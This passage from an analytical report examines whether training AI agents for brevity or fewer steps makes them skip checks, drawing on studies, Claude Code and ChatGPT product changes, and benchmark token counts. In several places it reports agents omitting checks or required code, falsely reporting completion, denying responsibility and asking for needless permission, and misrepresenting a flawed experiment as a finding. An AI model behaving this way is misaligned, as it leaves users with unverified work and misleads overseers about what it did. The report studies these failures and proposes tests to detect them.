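In programming, OTC's penalty lowered the score by 5 points compared with reinforcement learning alone, though it had seemed to do almost no harm on factual questions. Agents trained with Li and colleagues' own method used a third fewer tokens and solved slightly more problems. With a 35-billion-parameter model, token use fell from 5.2 million to 2.7 million, while the share of problems solved rose from 59.2% to 60.6%.

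Skipping a test run that mattered to the score would lower the agent's results on the hidden tests, but skipping other checks would not. One part of the method could discourage those other checks. It penalises the steps whose wording the model found most predictable, because such steps more often contained repeated calls, long stretches of reading or faulty commands. The command to run tests is often predictable too. Li and colleagues found that their agent still moved from reading to executing commands as a run went on, but this doesn't show that it kept running tests, because it could have been executing other commands.

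A narrower penalty would avoid this risk. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises steps that fixed rules identify as empty, such as a command that only waits or the third identical command in a row. An agent that edits the code between test runs is not penalised for rerunning the same tests.

### Telling skill from omission

Stronger agents can also finish in fewer steps because they make fewer mistakes. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's scores while the median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on the DeepSWE programming test and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. When the researchers read pairs of runs on the same tasks, they found that the original model had often dropped a requirement or tested too narrowly, while the trained model built its own reference solution or test inputs to check its work against.

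This is good evidence that an agent can test more carefully in fewer steps. However, the researchers concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed. Skipped checks would be more likely to show up in tasks that the trained model failed or passed by luck.

More thinking can also replace actions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer before acting performed better than those that reasoned briefly. They made fewer tool calls, and a larger share of those calls succeeded (over 70%). A length penalty on reasoning could therefore lead an agent to take more steps.

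A lower step count can also come from skipping tests. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) compares agents trained on examples without code execution to agents that learned to write and run tests. The first group took far fewer turns, but the second solved more of the hardest problems. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), a second model scored possible actions to guide the agent towards better ones. Steps fell from 15.2 to 12.2, and the number of problems solved fell from 57 to 51 out of 100, though that difference could be due to chance. The cost per problem still rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents.

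*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cut costs by an average of 32% by ending some coding runs early, and the share of problems solved fell by at most 0.2%. The method uses experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop and doesn't retrain the model. So a coding agent can do a lot of unnecessary work, but if it takes fewer steps after training with a penalty on steps, that doesn't show that the penalty removed only unnecessary work.

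Counting steps by type is more informative than counting only the total. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) records how often an agent tests its changes after editing, across 1,500 runs per training method. The trained agent took fewer steps and made fewer searches but ran more tests, which suggests that it became more skilled rather than skipping checks. A drop in testing would have been harder to interpret, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes also needs fewer repeat tests.

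Ye and colleagues looked at the 37 GAIA questions that their 9-billion-parameter model answered correctly in every run, both before training and at low effort afterwards. Calls still fell by 57.5% on these questions, so the reduction didn't come just from giving up on hard ones. But the comparison leaves out any question where skipping a check led to a wrong answer. A better test would plant errors that only a check can catch, such as an outdated figure on the first page a search returns, or a bug fix that breaks a distant part of the program. Researchers could then compare how often the same model catches these errors when trained with and without a step penalty.

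Few studies measure omitted checks directly, and there is even less evidence on false reports of completion. Wang, Ye, Chen, Li and their colleagues mainly measure whether their agents answer correctly or pass tests, and how many calls or tokens they use. The closest evidence comes from the length-penalised model that left working methods out of code it was supposed to return in full, but that model wasn't an agent. False reports should be easy to count, because researchers can compare what the agent tells the user with the harness's record of every command.

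## What happened when products were made to think or say less

In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that cut how much the agent reasoned, remembered or wrote. Users complained for weeks that it had become careless. Anthropic undid or fixed all three and explained them on April 23 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The episode can't show what training for brevity does, because none of the changes altered the models' parameters, but it is a rare record of how such cuts affected people's real work.

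| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected | Anthropic's stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, fewer tokens, more work within usage limits |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, then, because of a bug, on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Quicker and cheaper return to old sessions |
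| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less verbosity |

### A lower default

Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort when the model came out in February. Some users found that it occasionally thought for so long that the program looked frozen, and that it used a disproportionate number of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort scored slightly lower but was much faster on most tasks. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, called it a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users (Cherny (2026), in the Hacker News thread *Issue*). Anthropic made medium effort the default and announced the change in a dialog inside the program. Users could return to high effort with a single command.

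Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could switch back to high effort, which they could not have done if the change had been made in training. Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort control more visible, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 Anthropic restored the high default, and Opus 4.7 later defaulted to a still higher setting, "xhigh".

Medium effort may have been only slightly worse on average, as Anthropic's tests found. Suppose it fails on two more tasks in every hundred, both among the ten hardest. The average success rate falls by two percentage points, but the failure rate rises by twenty points for a user who brings only tasks that hard. The Hacker News thread is consistent with this, since several people who divide their work into small, closely specified tasks wrote that they had noticed no decline.

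Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, found the same thing on a very small scale. He ran one mid-tier model three times each at low, medium and high effort on two jobs, repairing code with eight planted faults and solving ten math and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code and a third longer on the problems. Saxton points out that any task small enough for him to mark exactly was one the model could already do at low effort. He also quotes a September 2026 post in which Anthropic warns that too much effort "can degrade answer quality". This is compatible with the company's statement in April that longer thinking generally gives better output.

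### Reasoning that disappeared from the history

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so its reasons for an edit remain available at later steps. If a user leaves a session for over an hour, the cached history expires and the system has to process all of it again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays Cherny's extreme case, a session with 900,000 tokens of history. At the launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol, reading that many tokens would cost 45 cents from a cache and $4.50 as ordinary input.

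Anthropic planned to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, because the cache was already lost by then and the deletion would cost nothing extra. But the code repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using tools, the model lost even the reasoning behind its current work and carried on without it. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

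The bug also wasted money, because each deletion made the next request miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their limits faster than expected. Yang and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they hid old tool results.

The damage suggests that reasoning can stay useful long after the step that produced it. Sol also did better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept its earlier reasoning, though compaction may explain part of the gain. A developer who judges reasoning only by whether it improves the next action would undervalue it.

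Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the bug, which had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in stale sessions. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Stale sessions are not unusual among heavy users. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones (Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

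### Twenty-five words between tool calls

On April 16 Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits four days after introducing them.

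Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the results of the other evaluations, and it says the limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. One bad result among many could be due to chance, though a drop in both models makes that less likely.

Even a loss this small can outweigh the saving. In the thirty-step task from the first section, removing 100 tokens of commentary from every step would save about 13 cents of the $1.63 bill. If the 3% means three percentage points of success, the saving exceeds the loss only when a finished task is worth less than about $4.30, and few programmers would delegate a thirty-step task worth so little.

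The limits covered only visible text and left the model free to reason at length, so it is less clear why they hurt. One user quoted by InfoQ thinks that short commentary leaves out the passages where the model would have detected mismatches between its work and its source. The user also reported finding brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user's workaround forced more checking, and InfoQ takes its success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis but gives no measurements.

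Besides the prompt, Anthropic used model training and changes to how the product presents thinking to make its models less wordy. The company writes that Opus 4.7 is verbose, and that this "makes it smarter on hard problems, but it also produces more output tokens". Anthropic therefore trained against a habit that it believed was partly useful.

That training may have removed only the useless part, but readers can't tell because Anthropic describes neither the method nor the result. The company could easily assess the prompt line by deleting it and running the tests again. To learn what the training did, it would need a second copy of the model that hadn't been trained this way, which Arora and Zanette had for their small models.

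### What one customer's logs recorded

The complaints gained wide attention through an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, the analysis found that Claude moved from a "research-first" to an "edit-first" style from late February into early March, reading less before it changed anything. Claw Times, relaying *The Register*, reports that the average number of times the agent read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected when the agent stopped early, denied responsibility for problems or asked for needless permission found no cases before March 8, then about 10 a day until the end of the month.

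These figures measure thoroughness, which the training experiments mostly did not. The cause of the changes is harder to establish, because the analysis also found that thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun to hide the model's thinking, so saved transcripts no longer showed it, and that Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to think since February 9. Hiding the thinking could explain why it was missing from transcripts, but not the missing file reads.

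A commenter who claimed to have written the analysis said that the sessions ran at maximum effort with self-regulated thinking turned off. If so, neither setting explains the change, and the caching bug came too late to have started it. The logs also come from one group's work, and another commenter suspected that dozens of agents writing code at once had made the codebase too tangled for any model to handle. Claude wrote the report. Part of what it describes may have had causes that Anthropic didn't find, or causes outside the product.

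Other evidence of a decline was mixed. One person in the thread pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem, though a tracker that starts a fresh session for every test would never trigger the idle-session bug. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told *Forbes* that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, hardly more than the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1.

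### Shorter waits or scarce chips

Many users thought Anthropic was rationing computing power. It had suffered outages, tightened usage limits at peak hours and kept its largest model, Mythos, from general release, which it said was for security reasons. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute. Anthropic told *Fortune* that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that compute was a constraint across the industry. It denied that this had caused the decline, and wrote in its own account, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

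That sentence is consistent with everything Anthropic disclosed if "models" means the parameters. But the company lowered the default effort knowing from its own tests that this slightly reduced intelligence, and it later called that the wrong tradeoff.

The changes alone don't show whether the provider wanted to shorten users' waits or reduce its own computation, because less thinking does both. The caching change gives the most reason to suspect a cost motive. One commenter quoted by InfoQ doubted that anyone returning to a session after an hour cared much about a few seconds' delay, and suspected that Anthropic wanted to make idle sessions cheaper. But users also had a reason to want the change, because reprocessing a long history counted against their limits.

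Cherny's first proposed remedy fits the financial incentives better. On April 6, he wrote that Anthropic would test a high default for Teams and Enterprise customers, even though this would use more tokens. Nolan cites a report in *The Information* that Anthropic had switched to charging enterprise customers by usage. If so, customers who paid for what they used would have been the first to get more reasoning back. But they may also have had harder work to do, and Anthropic restored the higher default for everyone the next day.

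### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI had faced a similar revolt in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as a system of models. A fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled harder ones, and a router chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over.

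OpenAI kept training the router on three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. It did not list cost as a signal. The first two signals depend on what users notice. If a quick answer is plainly bad, a user may switch to the reasoning model, which is evidence that the question needed more thought. A user who believes a confident wrong answer provides no such evidence. Measured correctness can catch that error only where OpenAI has a way to check the answer.

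The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been out of action for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (Willison (2025) reproduces the statement). Altman promised to adjust how the router selected models, show which model was answering and make it easier to request reasoning. He also promised to double the GPT-5 limits of customers on the $20 Plus plan and let them keep the older GPT-4o. Later that month OpenAI added a manual choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking. It also allowed up to 3,000 reasoning messages a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

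Much of the anger over GPT-5 had little to do with reasoning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who missed GPT-4o's warmth. Others disliked losing control, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that some suspected deception. The Decoder mentions a suspicion that OpenAI was routing costly requests to cheaper models.

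But Altman said soon after launch that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. For most people, then, the router used reasoning more often than they had chosen to. It could still have sent some subscribers' hard questions to the fast model, and a user who had always picked a reasoning model would notice that.

Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. From December 11, they got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for reasoning. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, while OpenAI told *WIRED* that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said that the router had reduced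 the number of daily users because reasoning could take minutes. It adds that routing to expensive models cost OpenAI money.

In this case, the cost and the users' impatience were both reasons for the same change. Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more, kept the router, though OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu in March 2026.

### Thinking time and unexplained complaints

OpenAI made smaller cuts to thinking times in ChatGPT's reasoning models. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by accident. On February 3 it shortened Standard again, and the next day it restored Extended, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). People who chose Extended had been getting less reasoning for 25 days. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts default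 thinking times, using experiments that balance answer quality against speed.

Users made similar complaints about OpenAI's models before reasoning models existed, though nobody has shown that the company was trying to save money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and the company denied making significant changes. Late that year many users found GPT-4 Turbo "lazy" because it left code unfinished or told them to complete it themselves. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December, saying that the behaviour was unintended and that it had not updated the model since November 11. In January 2024 it released a version meant to reduce the problem.

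Users made similar complaints in the second half of 2026, but there is less evidence about what caused them. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collects Reddit comments from late August saying that Perplexity's answers had become short and lazy and that Claude had turned terse. Two days earlier, the blog's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* had collected comments saying that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had become too wordy and buried simple answers. Both sets of users may have been right about their own products and tasks. But at almost any time, some customers want longer answers and others want shorter ones, so complaints alone are poor evidence that a product has changed.

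OpenAI also kept changing its defaults. In October 2026, a preset in ChatGPT's Work product switched from GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort to GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort for some subscribers. A user who looked only at the effort label would think the effort had been raised on the same model. OpenAI doesn't say which combination costs more to run.

### Which complaints change a product

Economising can become expensive when customers complain. After some customers had cancelled, Anthropic reset the usage limits of every Claude Code subscriber on April 23. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to use longer trials and gradual releases for any change that might trade intelligence for other benefits. In late October 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan, announced a month earlier, to cut the usage allowance of its $200 subscription, though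 it gave no reason.

Pressure from customers works best when the loss of quality is easy to see and many customers complain. Programmers notice when an agent repeats itself or breaks their code, but problems are harder to spot when an agent runs unattended. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ, worried that Claude Code was quietly handing tasks to a smaller model, wrote that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". Users can miss most errors in such work, so a company that listens to them will protect the visible work first.

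Users' impatience with slow answers is easier to notice than a check the model skipped, and it shows up in usage figures even when nobody complains. Free users who used the product less because answers were slow helped to end automatic reasoning for everyone on their plan. In *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), Maier argues that the seller of a hosted model controls its quality through a setting that the buyer can't see. Buyers can then judge the model only by its results, and many will notice a delay before they notice an error.

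Companies can also reverse some changes faster than others when users complain. Anthropic removed the word limits after four days and restored the old default effort after 34. If it had instead trained the model to write and think less, it would have had to train and release another model to undo the change. Maier counts 42 days between Opus 4.7 and its successor, and 60 between Opus 5, which users said buried answers in explanation, and Opus 5.5.

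## How much released models write, and how thorough they are

If the cost of serving models were the main influence on how companies train them, each new generation should write fewer tokens per task than the last. The testing firm Artificial Analysis provides a way to check this by counting the output tokens each model writes while completing the firm's Intelligence Index.

In April 2026, four of the highest-scoring models differed almost threefold in how many tokens they wrote. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 57 million tokens, Muse Spark 58 million, GPT-5.4 120 million at its "xhigh" effort setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 157 million at "max". Meta says it trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time, which fits the model's low count. Gemini's count was just as low, but Google may have achieved that another way.

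### From one model to the next

The table compares later models with earlier ones from the same developer, with the effort setting where the firm gives one.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (xhigh), 109 million | GPT-6 Astra (max), 42 million | −61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | +10–30% |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 58 million | Muse Spark 1.1, 94 million | +62% |
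| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | +8% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, 110 million | GLM-5.2 (max), 141 million | +28% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (max), 157 million | Claude Fable 5.2, 275 million | +75% |

Output fell in only one of the six comparisons, the one for GPT-6 Astra, but it fell sharply. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that it wrote about a third less than the median model in its price range. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that in Codex it used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5. Later that month, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, part of its cheaper line, with GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote somewhat more across effort levels (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026).

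The July increases for Meta and Z.ai, which come from Artificial Analysis (2026), are probably too low. The firm introduced a new version of its index in June, and GPT-5.4's output at the same setting fell from 120 million tokens on the old tests to 109 million on the new ones. If other models' counts fell by the same proportion, Muse Spark 1.1 wrote about 78% more than its predecessor would have on the same tests.

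Meta's engineers reported that Muse Spark 1.3 used fewer tokens and tool calls than version 1.2, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured slightly more output, and about 57% more input per task on agent evaluations. More input usually means more steps, longer tool results or both. Both findings could be right for their own tasks and settings, so a customer can't assume a developer's efficiency figure applies to other work.

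The increase for Claude is the least reliable figure in the table. Fable is a more expensive line than Opus, so the two are not strictly generations of one model. The tests also changed again in between. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) added long PDF documents and simulated work projects with thousands of source files, and dropped the GPQA science questions. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task then rose from $1.67 to $3.26 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from $0.95 to $1.99, though their prices did not change. Each model was therefore doing about twice as much billed work per task, so the harder tests alone could account for Claude's extra tokens.

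Comparing each model with the median on the same tests avoids most of this problem. Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times the median, according to the firm's figures as reported in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote about twice the median and GPT-6 Astra about two-thirds of it, so the leading developers are not converging on short output.

Over a longer period, the largest change in length came from developers adding hidden reasoning to models that used to answer directly. This made outputs longer, although pressure to cut costs would be expected to shorten them. The reasoning now accounts for most of the cost of runs that use it.

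Differences between companies fit the financial incentives better than the trend over time does. Serving probably takes a much larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares models' scores with the output tokens they use per task. A model is on the frontier if no other model scores higher with fewer tokens. In November, nearly all the models on the frontier were OpenAI's. The only one from another company was Fable 5.2, so no Gemini or Muse models were on it.

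Meta's counts rose after it began charging for tokens, which also fits. But Muse Spark 1.1 had become much better at agent work, which may take more writing, and OpenAI may be better than its rivals at making models efficient. Three companies are too few to separate these explanations.

### Why total use still grows

A provider's models can write more tokens overall while writing fewer per task. Suppose a customer sends 100 questions a day and the model spends 3,000 tokens on each. A new model needs only 1,000, which cuts the daily total from 300,000 tokens to 100,000. But the new model is also good enough that the customer starts giving it one programming job a day, which takes 500,000 tokens and raises the total to 600,000. The average number of tokens per request has almost doubled, even though each question takes a third as many as before.

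Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

When a model needs fewer tokens per task, subscribers may use it more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models' lower token use as a way to get more done within usage limits. A subscriber who always reaches the limit gets more work done for the same fee but costs OpenAI about as much to serve as before, so OpenAI saves money only on subscribers who stop short of the limit.

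### What the costliest settings show

Developers also keep offering ways to make models work longer. Muse Spark 1.3 came with a "max" setting above "xhigh", and Meta's Contemplating mode runs several agents on one problem at once. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task on the index and took more than four minutes to start its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 18 cents per task at low effort and 95 cents at max, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. That fivefold range in cost within one model is wider than any change in output between models in the table.

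A company that wanted brief work above all else wouldn't sell these settings. Demand for them seems to come from a minority of tasks, though. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks and expects no appreciable advantage over Claude Opus 5.5 for most others. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that many tasks already can't justify Fable 5.2's price.

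The token counts above are also limited because most describe models at or near their highest effort, where customers who pay by the token cover the cost of long reasoning. Pressure to economise should be strongest where customers don't pay for extra tokens, as with the fast model that free ChatGPT users get by default. The counts don't include that model, so they wouldn't change if OpenAI made it much terser.

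### Missing facts and wrong guesses

Shorter output does harm only if it leaves out something useful, which may be happening with GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says the model gives better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and it gained two points on the Intelligence Index. But it scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of how well models answer questions about code, because it was more likely to omit key facts. Artificial Analysis ran the test at max effort, so a low effort setting can't explain the drop.

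The theory predicts that models will omit facts when a developer rewards brevity and the training grader doesn't notice what is missing. But short answers generally score lower on tests that check for particular facts, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on HealthBench before OpenAI corrected for length. The facts missing here were important, so it is harder to dismiss the omissions as cut padding. Without the lengths of the answers on this test, it is uncertain whether brevity caused the omissions.

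GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Coding Agent Index, which measures only part of a model's coding work, and used a third as many tokens.

In April, the two of the four leading models that wrote the least were also the weakest at office work. On GDPval-AA, which tests real-world work tasks, Muse Spark scored 1427 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1320, compared with 1676 for GPT-5.4. If these are ordinary Elo ratings, GPT-5.4's work would beat Muse Spark's in about four comparisons out of five. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote more than Muse Spark, and office work was one of the areas where it improved most. The extra text could have made the work better, or the model could have written more because it was a more capable agent that read more files and finished more of the job.

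How often models guess is less closely related to how much they write. The firm's hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. The rate fell from 60% for GPT-6 Sol to 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote more and was also eight points more accurate. If accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 36% of all questions to 28%. The rate was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI describes as needing fewer tokens.

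A length penalty gives a model little reason to guess, because "I don't know" is shorter than most guesses. Guessing rates above 50% are high for models that people consult for facts, but a reward that gives full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know" would produce such rates however long the answers were. The effects of cost are therefore more likely to show in what models leave out than in how often they guess.

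### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

A benchmark with fixed answers rarely shows whether a model checked its work. The research group Epoch AI instead gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against the criteria it applies to employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

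The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria, and a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task.

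Astra checked too little in one pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Reading a few of the empty runs would probably have exposed the mistake. Fable 5.1 did too much on a design task, putting so much information into a chart that the chart was no longer clear.

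The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

Hong found that in research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. A penalty on steps could teach a model to stop at a first attempt. But the models also preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that misjudges its draft in this way would stop early even without such a penalty. Pointing out the faults in a draft would help to separate the two causes. If the model then revised the draft well, the cause was probably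 poor judgement. Minimal changes would suggest that it had learned to save effort.

The wordiest model's 17-point lead suggests that longer work produces better results on tasks that a program can't grade. Other tests of professional work give conflicting results on this. On GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, even though it did poorly in software engineering.

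Agents are finishing more real jobs than they used to, whatever effect cost pressure has on their thoroughness. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare agents' work on freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Better harnesses account for part of the improvement.

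### One model, trained with and without the penalty

Released models differ in size, training data, skill and effort settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a length penalty. Shorter output from a larger model may also not save a company anything. At launch, each GPT-6 Astra token cost two and a half times as much as a GPT-5.6 Sol token, perhaps because Astra is larger. If the price ratio reflects the computation involved, Astra would use only about 17% less computation than Sol when writing a third as many tokens. On the Intelligence Index, where the two models had equal scores, Astra cost more per task despite writing less.

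A direct test would take one model just before reinforcement learning and train some copies with the penalty and some without it. All the copies would train on the same problems for the same number of steps, then run in the same harness at the same effort settings. Arora and Zanette made this comparison with small models on math problems. For agents, the test should use planted errors and compare each final report with the harness's log.

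Researchers would need to train several copies of the model with each reward, because chance can greatly affect the results of training, as it did in Lee and colleagues' repeated runs. They would also need many tasks. If unpenalised agents catch 90% of the planted errors and penalised ones catch 85%, researchers would need about 700 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. They could also cut off some unpenalised copies at the length the penalised ones typically reach. If the penalised copies still caught fewer errors than the cut-off copies, the harm would come from habits learned in training rather than from the limit on length.

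Developers may already have most of the models needed for this test. They normally choose a penalty's strength by training trial versions at several strengths, probably including one with no penalty. Testing those versions on planted errors would cost far less than training them did.
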